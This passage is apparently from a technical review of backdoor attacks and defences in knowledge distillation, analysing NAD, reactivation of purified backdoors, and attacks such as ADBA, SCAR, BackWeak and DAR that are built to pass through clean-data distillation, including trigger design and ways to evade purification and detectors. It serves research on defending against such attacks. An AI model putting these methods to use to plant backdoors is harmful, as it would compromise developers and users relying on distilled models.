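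Some of their other experiments suggest that the teacher's purity matters less than this account implies. They trained one teacher from scratch on the 5% of clean data, so it could not contain the backdoor, but its accuracy was only 61.21%. Against BadNets, its student had an ASR of 4.55%, barely lower than the 4.77% with the fine-tuned teacher, and its clean accuracy was nearly seven points lower (74.53% compared with 81.17%). Averaged over all the attacks, teachers trained from scratch also reduced the ASR by more than 80 points, and they did better than fine-tuned ones against Trojan.

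In one BadNets run, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 85.86%. After one epoch of NAD, clean accuracy had fallen to 47.25% and the ASR was 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR was 4.21%. These results fit a simpler explanation, in which the attention term first disrupts the network, including the backdoor, and training on clean images then rebuilds the useful part because only that part reduces the loss. If so, the teacher would mainly guide the recovery.

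The teacher's flaws can reach the student if training goes on too long. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs, the student overfitted to its partly purified teacher. Repeating the procedure five times did not help, and in some cases raised the ASR by about two points. Their remedy is to stop training when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, at around the fifth epoch. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so this rule relies on clean accuracy levelling off before the student has absorbed much of the remaining backdoor.

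### The adaptive test

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about NAD. They reasoned that this attacker would want a trigger that barely shifts the model's attention. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly in the middle, where the network already responds strongly, so the researchers moved the BadNets square from the corner to the centre. They then varied the square's strength by multiplying its pixel values by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1.

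| Trigger strength $\alpha$ | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Clean accuracy, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85% | 7.51% | 4.92% | 80.32% |
| 0.5 | 99.87% | 7.65% | 3.98% | 78.91% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 12.65% | 4.08% | 80.38% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90.77% | 5.83% | 80.41% |

At full strength, the central trigger survived fine-tuning almost intact. NAD still removed it, even though the teacher probably had a very high ASR of its own.

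This is a weak test of an informed attacker, though. The attacker hid the trigger from the attention maps by guessing a good position, and did not optimise anything against the teacher or the distillation loss. Three of the four settings made the trigger fainter, which also made the backdoor easier to remove with plain fine-tuning. The adaptive attack's best ASR was 5.83%, about one percentage point above the ordinary corner patch (4.77%) and far below Trojan (19.63%), a 2018 attack that predates NAD. By the standard of Tramèr and colleagues, a gain this small is a warning sign. Li and colleagues left more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

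The defender also had an advantage in this test. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20,000 for the full-strength trigger and 10,000 for the others, but a real defender would not know which trigger the attacker had chosen.

A stronger attacker would exploit the fact that the teacher comes from their own model. The defender's procedure is public and takes little compute, so the attacker can gather some clean images, run it in advance and see how much of the backdoor survives. They could also train the backdoored model so that its attention maps already resemble a clean model's. The attention term would then be small from the start and do little to disturb the backdoor.

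*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) comes closest to this second idea. Its defence, GraphNAD, adapts attention distillation to graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked items such as molecules. The adaptive attacker adds the attention distillation loss when training the triggers, so that the backdoored model's attention matches a clean model's. Before any defence, this lowered the ASR slightly on two of the four datasets. After GraphNAD, the ASR was below 10%. This is better evidence than the central patch because the attacker optimises against the quantity that the defence uses. However, it is only one attack, built on one existing method, against a related defence for a different kind of network. Matching a clean model's attention also does not simulate the defender's whole procedure.

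### Sensitivity to the loss weight

Li and colleagues also used a different $\beta$ for each attack in their main experiments. A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but eventually ruins the model, which lost more than 50 points of clean accuracy at a $\beta$ of 50,000. For defenders who do not know the attack, they recommend raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable threshold. This advice is practical, but the published table does not show how well NAD works when defenders choose $\beta$ this way.

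Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, used NAD as a baseline for their own defence and found it sensitive to $\beta$. They tried eight values from 500 to 10,000 for each of six attacks on four datasets and reported the best results. On VGGFace2, a dataset of face photographs, the best settings cut the average ASR from 99.3% to 5.0% but also cut clean accuracy from 91.4% to 48.9%. A defender would be unlikely to deploy such an inaccurate model, even with its low ASR.

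*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) later found a much smaller advantage over fine-tuning. It gave both methods 5% clean data and used a larger network than the original paper. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over six attacks was 11.97% with NAD and 13.19% with fine-tuning. On traffic signs, it was 25.06% and 35.05%. Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, ASR was 44.86% with NAD and 54.37% with fine-tuning, whereas the original paper reported 9.18% and 75.08% for its clean-label attack, which also leaves labels correct. Huo and Wolter were promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason to tune NAD well. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune it well either, so their figures may be closer to what NAD achieves in practice.

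NAD also hardly affects some newer attacks that, like these, were not designed to beat it. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. NAD needs the channels of a convolutional network and does not carry over to the language part of the model, so the paper tests it on the image encoder alone. The ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on ordinary questions dropped by about three points. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between the model's weights and the hardware that runs it. Two versions kept an ASR of 100% after NAD, which can change only the weights. NAD does work against some attacks on distillation itself. Wang and Zhao report that it drastically lowered the ASR of their backdoor in both teachers and students.

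### Backdoors that return after purification

All these tests measure whether the original trigger still works. A low ASR could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the trigger no longer activates a backdoor that is still in the weights. The difference matters if an attacker can act again after purification.

Min, Qin and colleagues (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, 2024) measured how easily backdoors return. They purified models with five defences, then retuned each model for five epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. For CIFAR-10, one to ten of the images were poisoned, depending on the attack. They kept this number low because even a clean model can learn a backdoor from scratch if it sees enough poisoned examples. A purified model that relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean one must have retained something from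 its original training.

The two controls were a model that had never had a backdoor and "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered images with their correct labels. The table averages the results over four attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
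| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Judged by ASR alone, the five purified models looked almost as safe as the controls, but a few images were enough to restore their backdoors. None of the five defences uses distillation. ANP prunes neurons, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains against it. Min and colleagues did not test NAD, so their results do not apply to it directly. NAD also starts from the backdoored weights and trains briefly on clean data, which suggests that it has the same weakness but does not prove it.

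Min and colleagues explain this by how far purification moves the weights. They blended each purified model's weights with those of the backdoored original and measured the ASR of the result. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other defences, it passed 20% when the backdoored model's share was still around half or less. Ordinary purification seems to stop at the first set of weights where the trigger fails, which is still close to the backdoored model. They therefore propose Path-Aware Minimization, a defence that computes each update at a point shifted back towards the backdoored weights and so pushes the model further away from them. On the same four attacks, its average ASR rose only from 2.2% to 4.6% after retuning.

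Retuning requires access to the weights, or to the data that someone later uses to fine-tune the purified model. Min and colleagues also designed an attack on the inputs, which they call query-based. They train a small network to add a perturbation to each triggered image, so that the purified model responds as its retuned copy would. The attacker therefore needs more than queries, because training the network requires that retuned copy. The perturbations raised the ASR on purified models by 66.13 points on average. They had little effect on a clean model, partly because the training penalises perturbations that affect one. Perturbations prepared against one defence gave an average ASR of 32.1% on models purified by the others.

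NAD itself was among the six defences in a companion test. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) changed the trigger rather than the purified model, adding the same small perturbation to every image. On CIFAR-10, NAD had reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.26% to 29.04%. An attacker with full access to the purified model raised the average to 97.16%, and one who could only query the model and see its scores reached 54.04%. An attacker with no access to it reached 99.51% by purifying their own copies of the backdoored model with three other defences and preparing the perturbation on those copies, though the limit on the perturbation's size was different.

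The query-only figure includes some failed searches. Against the Blended attack, NAD left an ASR of 47.64% with the original trigger, but the altered trigger achieved only 14.14%, so a sensible attacker would have kept the original. Taking the better of the two triggers for each of the seven attacks gives an average ASR of about 67%.

A more serious difficulty is that such perturbations can also work on a clean model. Zhu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the attack with full access succeeded 85.00% of the time on a clean model, so NAD's 97.16% is only about 12 points above the baseline. The query-only attack succeeded 56.98% of the time on a clean model, slightly more often than on models purified with NAD. Most of the apparent reactivation on CIFAR-10 could therefore be ordinary adversarial perturbation. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the attack with full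 access succeeded 71.04% of the time on purified models and 39.76% on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues also compared internal activations and found that purified models still responded to the original trigger much as the backdoored models had. This evidence does not depend on the perturbations, and it supports their claim that the backdoor lies dormant.

The same problem affects *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), which looks for entirely different triggers that activate the same backdoor. They define the "backdoor direction" as the difference between the model's average internal features on triggered images and on clean ones. Their attack then perturbs a clean image until the model predicts the target class and its features move in that direction. They tested models purified with fine-tuning, NAD and a third defence, BAN. They report that alternative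 triggers could still reach an ASR above 90%, even where a defence had cut the original trigger's ASR to the level of random guessing.

Such success rates alone are not surprising, because the attacker has full access to the model and computes a new perturbation for each image. Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached their chosen class for every image on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is the direction in which the features move. Abad and colleagues found that a standard targeted attack, which aims only at the target class, could also move the features in the backdoor direction. This is stronger evidence than the success of their own attack, which optimises for the direction it is supposed to reveal.

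## Backdoors built to survive distillation

NAD starts from the attacker's own weights, so traces of the backdoor can stay in them. A developer who trains a new student from random weights, on images that nobody has altered, seems much safer. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers built several attacks on image classifiers to get past this protection. In each, the attacker publishes a tampered teacher, the victim distils it on clean data, and the trigger then works on the student. (Others have adapted the first of these attacks to language models.)

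### Training against a surrogate student

An ordinary backdoor attack trains the teacher until the trigger works on the teacher, so the attacker doesn't know whether it will work on the student. Yunjie Ge and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA), which trains the teacher, the trigger and a surrogate student together. The surrogate imitates the teacher on clean images, as the victim's student will later do, and the attacker uses the surrogate's behaviour to adjust the attack.

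Suppose two candidate triggers both make the teacher classify a car photograph as a lorry. After distillation, the surrogate outputs "car" with the first trigger and "lorry" with the second. An attacker with only the teacher could not tell which trigger was better, but an attacker with the surrogate can see that it is the second. ADBA uses the same kind of information from the surrogate to change a single trigger in many small steps, rather than to choose between finished triggers.

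The code for ADBA is not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version to compare with BackWeak. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes from ImageNet. They distilled each teacher into three smaller networks, using each of three methods. Response-based distillation matches the teacher's output probabilities, feature-based distillation matches its internal features, and relation-based distillation matches relationships, such as how similar its representations of two images are. The table gives the range over the nine students.

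| Dataset | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Teacher's clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 89.8–96.8% | 73.8% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 90.1% | 53.8–96.0% | 27.3% | 74.1% |

The ImageNet figures do not show a working backdoor. Adding the trigger raised the share of images that the teacher assigned to the target class by only 17.6 percentage points. Since the ASR was 90.1%, the teacher must already have been assigning roughly 70% of ordinary images to that class, so it was close to predicting the target class for every image.

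This failure may be due more to the test than to ADBA. Wang and Zhao capped ADBA's trigger at 1/31 of the pixel range to make the comparison with their own faint trigger fair, but the tightest cap Ge and colleagues had evaluated was 1/10. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative, although there too the teacher lost 17 points of clean accuracy, which a careful developer would notice.

### A teacher that ignores the trigger

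An ADBA teacher responds to its trigger, so a good backdoor detector could find the backdoor. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCAR, an attack with the harder goal of producing a teacher that classifies even triggered images correctly, while the students distilled from it misclassify them.

They first tried the simpler approach of masking an ADBA teacher's backdoor. They fine-tuned the teacher until, on triggered images, the logit of the true class was just above that of the target class. For example, masking might change the car and lorry logits for a triggered car photograph from 2 and 6 to 4.1 and 4.0, so that the teacher narrowly classifies it as a car. Because a student never imitates its teacher perfectly, they hoped that small errors would make the student classify the photograph as a lorry.

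On CIFAR-10, masking reduced the teacher's attack success rate (ASR) to 6.9%. The students were compact networks for small devices, and their ASR was 93–99% in MobileNet-V2, 49–81% in ShuffleNet-V2 and 31–35% in EfficientViT. On 50 ImageNet classes, no student's ASR exceeded 46%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning based only on the teacher's outputs, without accounting for distillation. In the example, the victim's student is never trained on the triggered photograph, so the logits 4.1 and 4.0 never enter its loss. The student's own logits for that photograph need not be close, and the masking step does not control which class the student predicts. However, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the teacher's last layer, so their results do not rule out masking in general.

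SCAR therefore brings the surrogate student into the objective, which has two levels. At the inner level, the surrogate $S$ learns from the current teacher $T$ on clean images, just as a victim's student would:

$$\min_S \;\; \mathrm{CE}(y, p_S(x)) + \delta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

This is the usual distillation loss, with a weight of $\delta$ on matching the teacher. At the outer level, the attacker changes the teacher to minimise the sum of four terms, to which Chen and colleagues gave equal weight in their main experiments:

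$$\mathrm{CE}(y, p_T(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(y, p_T(x\oplus\eta)) + \mathrm{CE}(y, p_S(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(y_t, p_S(x\oplus\eta))$$

Here $x \oplus \eta$ is again an image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target class. With "lorry" as the target, the four terms make these demands:

1. The teacher classifies an ordinary car photograph as a car.
2. The teacher classifies the same photograph as a car when it has the trigger.
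3. The surrogate classifies the ordinary photograph as a car.
4. The surrogate classifies the triggered photograph as a lorry.

The second and fourth demands would conflict if the surrogate copied the teacher perfectly, but it copies the teacher only on clean images, so the two models can differ on triggered ones. The attacker cannot set the surrogate's weights directly, because the inner level determines them. The attacker can change only the teacher, and so searches for one whose outputs on clean images cause a model that imitates them to misclassify triggered images.

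Chen and colleagues tested SCAR with three teacher networks: ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ViT (a vision transformer). Each cell for a student gives three ASRs in per cent, for response-based, feature-based and relation-based distillation, in that order.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.0 / 98.2 / 98.4 | 86.3 / 77.3 / 90.1 |
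| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.5 | 99.2 / 99.7 / 99.7 | 95.1 / 96.2 / 97.2 | 90.4 / 72.6 / 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 1.7 | 95.0 / 89.5 / 98.3 | 93.9 / 89.7 / 87.1 | 84.6 / 88.2 / 80.9 |
| ImageNet (50 classes), ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 81.7 / 74.3 / 92.0 | 72.9 / 57.6 / 62.6 | 53.6 / 53.0 / 61.2 |

The attack also worked on students that imitated the teacher's features or relationships, although the surrogate had imitated only the teacher's outputs. It worked with four surrogate networks, and when the victim gave the distillation term up to five times as much weight. ASR fell to between 55% and 76% when the victim distilled on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and combines its photographs with shrunken ones from ImageNet. Chen and colleagues ran published backdoor detectors on the teachers, but these did not reliably find the backdoor.

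Computing a malicious teacher took about 21 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for the ImageNet classes. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, citing limited time and computing resources, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The paper also offers a proposition to explain why student and teacher behave differently. It assumes that the teacher has some information about triggered images that is unrelated to the ordinary task, and that the student does not receive this information. The conclusion is that the teacher has at least as much information about these images as the student does. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, because removing part of a representation cannot add information to it. The difference could also be zero, and the proposition does not imply that a student with less information will choose the attacker's class.

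### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

A simpler explanation for SCAR's results is that the trigger could fool the student even without a backdoor. Before training the malicious teacher, Chen and colleagues compute a trigger pattern that fools both a clean teacher and a clean student distilled from it. They acknowledge that it resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a pattern that misleads even clean models on most images and often carries over from one network to another.

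SCAR depends more on this trigger than on its surrogate. With a ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-10, replacing the trigger with a white patch cut ASR to 1–2% in all nine students. Keeping the trigger but dropping the surrogate left ASR above 80% in MobileNet-V2 but as low as 5% in EfficientViT.

Applying the trigger to a student distilled from a clean teacher would help show how much of the attack success rate (ASR) comes from tampering with the teacher. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of exactly 0 for every clean model. These can hardly be measurements with the trigger applied, since they designed the trigger to fool clean models. Exact zeros would be surprising even without the trigger, because an ordinary classifier puts a few images in the wrong class. The zeros look like placeholders. If so, the paper does not show how much the tampering contributes to the student's ASR.

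Wang and Zhao ran this check on ADBA. On CIFAR-10, its trigger had an ASR of 85–97% on clean models. With response-based distillation, the ASR was 95.6% on a clean MobileNet-V2 student and 91.6% on a student of the backdoored teacher, so the backdoor training had made the trigger slightly less effective.

They also weakened ADBA's trigger in stages on CIFAR-10. Once it no longer affected a clean teacher, student ASR was between 7% and 19%. They take this as evidence that ADBA relies on adversarial strength rather than on simulated distillation. But ASR on the backdoored teacher had also fallen, to 8%, so the student had almost no backdoor to inherit at that setting.

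The test of SCAR used a simplified stand-in called OSCAR, which computes the same kind of trigger and trains the teacher to ignore it, but has no surrogate. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the largest change allowed to each pixel increases, measured in steps out of 255. The second column shows how many percentage points the trigger added to a clean teacher's predictions of the target class.

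| Largest pixel change | Effect on a clean teacher | ASR, OSCAR teacher | ASR, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5–4.9% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 29.9–34.0% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2–68.5% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 84.2–88.1% |

The attack on students worked well only when the trigger was already a strong adversarial perturbation. Wang and Zhao argue that the trigger would fool almost any model except the teacher, which the attacker has trained to resist it. They conclude that SCAR does not plant a backdoor that passes to the student.

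OSCAR is weaker than SCAR, however, and the surrogate clearly strengthens the attack. In the original tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 teacher, it raised EfficientViT's ASR from 5–54% to 77–90%. In the OSCAR results with a pixel limit of 16, the trigger was much less effective on students than on a clean teacher, so the students had apparently inherited some of their teacher's resistance. SCAR's surrogate may help the attacker stop the student from inheriting that resistance, which would leave the student about as vulnerable as a clean model, but no more vulnerable. Measuring how well the full SCAR trigger works on clean students would settle the question.

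The victim suffers the same misclassification either way, but the distinction affects which defence can help. If the trigger fools clean models, cleaning the teacher cannot help, and the developer needs to make the student robust to perturbations instead. When Chen and colleagues applied NAD to a SCAR teacher before distillation, MobileNet-V2 students still had an ASR of 89–99.9%; after fine-pruning, ASR was 97–99%. SampDetox, which processes each image before the student classifies it, reduced ASR further, to between 53% and 76%, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

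An attacker with a strong universal perturbation also has little need to tamper with a teacher. Wang and Zhao argue that a true backdoor is still more useful, particularly outside the laboratory. A simple printed patch stuck on an object can trigger it, while a finely computed perturbation may not survive changes in lighting or camera angle. They know of no physical tests of backdoors that pass through distillation, so this advantage remains theoretical for such backdoors.

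### Weak triggers and slight shifts in the soft labels

Wang and Zhao designed BackWeak to address their own objection. They call a trigger weak if it raises the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target class by no more than about 10 percentage points. With such a trigger, a high attack success rate (ASR) in the student must come mostly from the teacher.

BackWeak uses no surrogate. The attacker trains a clean teacher, computes a faint trigger that has little effect on this teacher, and then fine-tunes the teacher on triggered images, changing the weights only slightly. Wang and Zhao suppose that small changes make the teacher adapt features it already uses, which also respond to ordinary images. Large changes, they suppose, would let it learn the trigger as a separate case without changing its answers on ordinary images.

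Suppose the trigger is a faint texture, and the road in a car photograph looks slightly like it. A clean teacher gives the photograph soft labels of 0.60 for car, 0.22 for lorry and 0.17 for carrot. The altered teacher gives 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. It still answers "car", so its accuracy does not change. But over thousands of photographs, the student can learn that the texture counts slightly towards "lorry". When an attacker adds the texture at full strength, the student may answer "lorry".

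The evidence for this mechanism is indirect but fairly good. When fine-tuning steps were as large as those in ordinary training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in the teacher and about 4% in the students. With much smaller steps, it was 99.9% in the teacher and more than 97% in the students. A high teacher ASR is therefore a poor predictor of whether the backdoor will transfer.

Student ASR also depended on the victim's temperature, rising from 21.1% at temperature 1 to 96.0% at temperature 3. Higher temperatures give more influence to the ratios among the wrong classes, where slight shifts towards the target class would appear.

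Student ASR also depended on $\alpha$, the weight on the soft labels in the student's loss.

| $\alpha$ | Student ASR | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 88.1% |

In this test, relying mainly on true labels removed most of the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Developers should not expect the same result in general, because the teacher's clean accuracy was only 87.2% and the student had little to gain from imitating it. With a teacher much better than its student, a low $\alpha$ would lose more of the benefit of distillation.

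The main experiments used a ResNet-34 teacher and gave the attacker and victim separate halves of each dataset. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 99.97% in the teacher and between 89% and 99.9% in eight of the nine students. The ninth, a ShuffleNet-V2 student trained with relation-based distillation, had an ASR of 60.8%. On the ImageNet classes, student ASR ranged from 69.7% to 98.5%. The trigger's ASR on clean models was below 6% throughout, so almost all of the effect came from the tampering. With a RegNet teacher, the trigger's ASR was 13.1% on a clean student, slightly above the limit for a weak trigger, compared with 98.1% on the corresponding student of the backdoored teacher.

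Wang and Zhao then replaced the computed trigger with a plain white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The patch had almost no effect on a clean teacher, but student ASR was 75.3%, 87.5% and 91.4% under the three kinds of distillation. This is perhaps the strongest evidence that a real backdoor can pass through clean data, because nobody had optimised the patch to fool a model. It also shows that earlier patch backdoors failed at least partly because of how attackers had trained the teacher.

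BackWeak has an important weakness, which Wang and Zhao acknowledge. They applied NAD to three backdoored teachers before distilling them:

| Teacher network | Teacher ASR, before and after NAD | Student ASR, without and with NAD | Teacher's clean accuracy, before and after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.97% → 5.8% | 97.5% → 3.3% | 88.0% → 70.7% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% → 5.8% | 99.3% → 3.2% | 86.1% → 77.1% |
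| RegNet | 99.9% → 11.1% | 96.6% → 9.8% | 87.3% → 63.0% |

The remaining ASR is close to what the trigger achieves on clean models, so NAD had erased the backdoor as far as tests with this trigger can show. NAD damaged the teachers badly, but the students lost only three to five points of clean accuracy, probably because they also learned from true labels. Wang and Zhao explain that the slight shifts carrying the backdoor are too fragile to survive substantial retraining.

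BackWeak was not designed to withstand NAD, so the result is good evidence that NAD works against BackWeak as published, but much weaker evidence that it works against attackers who plan for purification.

### Triggers that clean images already contain

The attacks described so far work around the trigger's absence from clean data. *INK* (2023) instead builds the trigger from a property that natural images already have. The backdoored teacher then acts as a "poisoned labeler", giving false labels to some of the victim's clean images. In the paper's tests, the student's ASR was similar to or higher than the teacher's.

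Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, developed this into an automatic method called DAR, short for Discover-and-Relabel. The attacker first chooses one aspect of an image. In the spatial version, it is a small square of pixels in the bottom-right corner. In the frequency version, it is the low-frequency content, which describes smooth variation across the whole image. The attacker then looks for a pattern that many clean images nearly share. If $\phi(x)$ is the chosen aspect of image $x$ and $p$ is the common pattern, an image follows the rule when

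$$d(\phi(x), p) < t$$

where $d$ is a distance and $t$ is a threshold that sets how many images qualify. In the main experiments, about 5% of images did so in the spatial version and 3% in the frequency version. The attacker relabels only those training images as the target class, without changing a pixel, and trains the teacher. At test time, they replace the corner or the low-frequency content of any image with $p$.

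Suppose many photographs have plain grey road or floor in the bottom-right corner. The attacker trains a teacher to label every image with such a corner as a lorry. A victim then distils this teacher into a student, using a million photographs that the attacker never altered. About 50,000 of them have the grey corner, so the student is trained on that many examples pairing the trigger with the false label.

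The argument for clean distillation depends on the trigger being absent from clean images. But clean images are just images that nobody has tampered with, so an attacker can study ordinary photographs and choose a trigger that already appears in them. Learning the backdoor then directly reduces the student's loss, as it would if someone had poisoned the distillation set.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the full ImageNet dataset. The table gives teacher ASR followed by student ASR for two pairs of networks.

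| Attack | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to a half-width ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 0.1% |
| Blend | 99.9% → 0.1% | 99.6% → 0.1% |
| Refool | 97.7% → 0.8% | 96.4% → 1.0% |
| WaNet | 99.98% → 0.1% | 98.3% → 0.6% |
| DAR, spatial | 99.95% → 96.2% | 99.9% → 94.8% |
| DAR, frequency | 100% → 96.7% | 100% → 99.0% |

Lee and colleagues report an ASR above 96% after clean distillation, but this holds in only three of the four DAR cases. The exception is the spatial version in the smaller pair. ASR was also lower in students of other designs. In EfficientNetV2-B0, it was 89.9% for the spatial version and 84.6% for the frequency version. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, it was 88.4% for the spatial version and 96.2% for the frequency version. These rates are still high, but the four comparison attacks were not designed to survive distillation, and Lee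 and colleagues did not compare DAR with ADBA, SCAR or BackWeak.

True labels work against DAR because they contradict the teacher on exactly the images that contain the pattern. In the smaller pair, reducing the weight on the soft labels from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the spatial version's ASR from 94.8% to 52.5%. The frequency version's ASR fell only to 94.8%.

Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish DAR from adversarial perturbations by blurring and compressing the triggered images. Mild blurring cut the ASR of a universal perturbation from 82.9% to 25.9%, while DAR's stayed above 99% at every setting. This shows that DAR's trigger is robust, but a robust trigger could in principle fool a clean model too, and they did not report how often it does.

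A better reason to believe that DAR plants a real backdoor is that the attacker picks the pattern because it is common, without considering the target class or checking the pattern's effect on any model. Across three target classes on a 100-class ImageNet subset, Lee and colleagues measured student ASR of 79–86% with the spatial version and about 97% with the frequency version. Common patterns would be very unlikely to push clean models towards whichever class the attacker had picked.

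They also argue that the attack works only when the distillation set contains enough images that follow the rule. To test this, they distilled on 50 ImageNet classes. Student ASR for the two versions was 94.7% and nearly 100% when those classes included the target class, and exactly 0 for both when they did not. But removing one class should leave many images with the pattern in the other classes, so the zeros may only mean that the student had no output for the target class or never learned to use it. The test shows that the attacker needs the victim to keep the target class, but it is weak evidence about the pattern itself.

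DAR's strength may also make it easier to detect. The teacher has to misclassify ordinary images that contain the pattern, which lowers its accuracy. A clean ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. If the backdoored one misclassified every image containing the pattern, 5% or 3% of the total, it should lose about 3.8 or 2.3 points. The actual losses were 3.6 and 2.1, so the teacher probably assigns several per cent of all clean images to the target class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, each should get about 0.1%. A developer could count the teacher's predictions on clean images and look for a class that is predicted far too often, but none of the defences that Lee and colleagues tried does this.

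On ResNet-50, the frequency version kept an ASR of at least 99.8% against all five methods tried for repairing a backdoored teacher. The spatial version was much less resistant. Fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 35.2%, fine-pruning to 43.6%, and CLP, which removes channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input, to 0%. The CLP result needs confirmation, because the reported clean accuracy afterwards, 78.4%, is higher than that of an unattacked model. On ResNet-18, fine-tuning reduced the frequency version's ASR to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 54.7%.

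Clean data can also expose a purified model to DAR's trigger, this time with the correct labels. The defences that needed data received 1% of the ImageNet training set, about 13,000 images. Around 640 of these would contain the spatial pattern, each a counterexample to the backdoor. Yet the frequency version resisted such training on ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues suggest that its pattern occurs mostly in certain classes, so the model cannot forget the backdoor without losing features it uses to recognise those classes.

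They name NAD among their defences but give no results for it. NAD would be a particularly useful test because it has little effect on channels that clean images do not activate, whereas DAR seems to use channels that they do activate. Lee and colleagues identified the channels that contribute most to the target class on triggered images, then measured how much those channels contribute on clean images. For the four older attacks, the top four channels ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles of all channels. For the two versions of DAR, they ranked at the 28th and 79th percentiles in the teacher. NAD should therefore be able to affect much of the backdoor, though perhaps only by damaging useful features too.

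### What the attacker has to know

ADBA, SCAR, BackWeak and DAR all give the attacker full control over the teacher's training and none over the student's, but they make different assumptions about the victim.

| Attack | Surrogate student | What the victim must do for the attack to work well | Trigger's ASR on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | Yes | Train a student that responds to the trigger as the surrogate did | 85–97% on CIFAR-10, about 1% on 50 ImageNet classes |
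| SCAR | Yes | Distil on images similar to the attacker's | Not reported |
| BackWeak | No | Give enough weight to soft labels and leave the teacher unpurified | 2–13% |
| DAR | No | Use images that contain the pattern, and keep the target class | Not reported |

SCAR worked with several combinations of surrogate and student, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the student. It depends more on the attacker and victim having similar data. Its main tests let both use the same training images, which favours the attacker, and ASR dropped when the victim used CINIC-10. BackWeak's students kept a very high ASR on CINIC-10, although their clean accuracy fell. DAR's attacker can find a common pattern with very few images. On 100 ImageNet classes, less than half a per cent of the training set was enough to find patterns about as common as intended.

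The tests cover a narrow range of students. All are image classifiers, and only DAR's experiments include the full set of ImageNet classes. ADBA, SCAR and BackWeak have results for three kinds of distillation, but in the DAR experiments the students match only the teacher's output probabilities. Most of the students also learned from true labels. A developer with only unlabelled images has to rely entirely on the teacher, and the results for different values of $\alpha$ suggest that BackWeak and DAR would work at least as well in that case.

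The defenders in these experiments also only repair the teacher before distillation or filter the student's inputs afterwards. During distillation, they accept every soft label the teacher produces, even when the labels contradict the true ones or put far too many images in one class.

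## Defences that filter a distrusted teacher

A developer may suspect that a teacher has a backdoor and still want to use it, perhaps because no trusted model is as accurate. NAD repairs the backdoored model itself. Three defences from 2023 and 2024 instead train a new student and try to pass on only the teacher's benign knowledge. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so each of these defences relies on an indirect sign of a backdoor. An attacker who knows which sign a defence uses can try to build a teacher that doesn't show it.

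### Evening out the teacher's features

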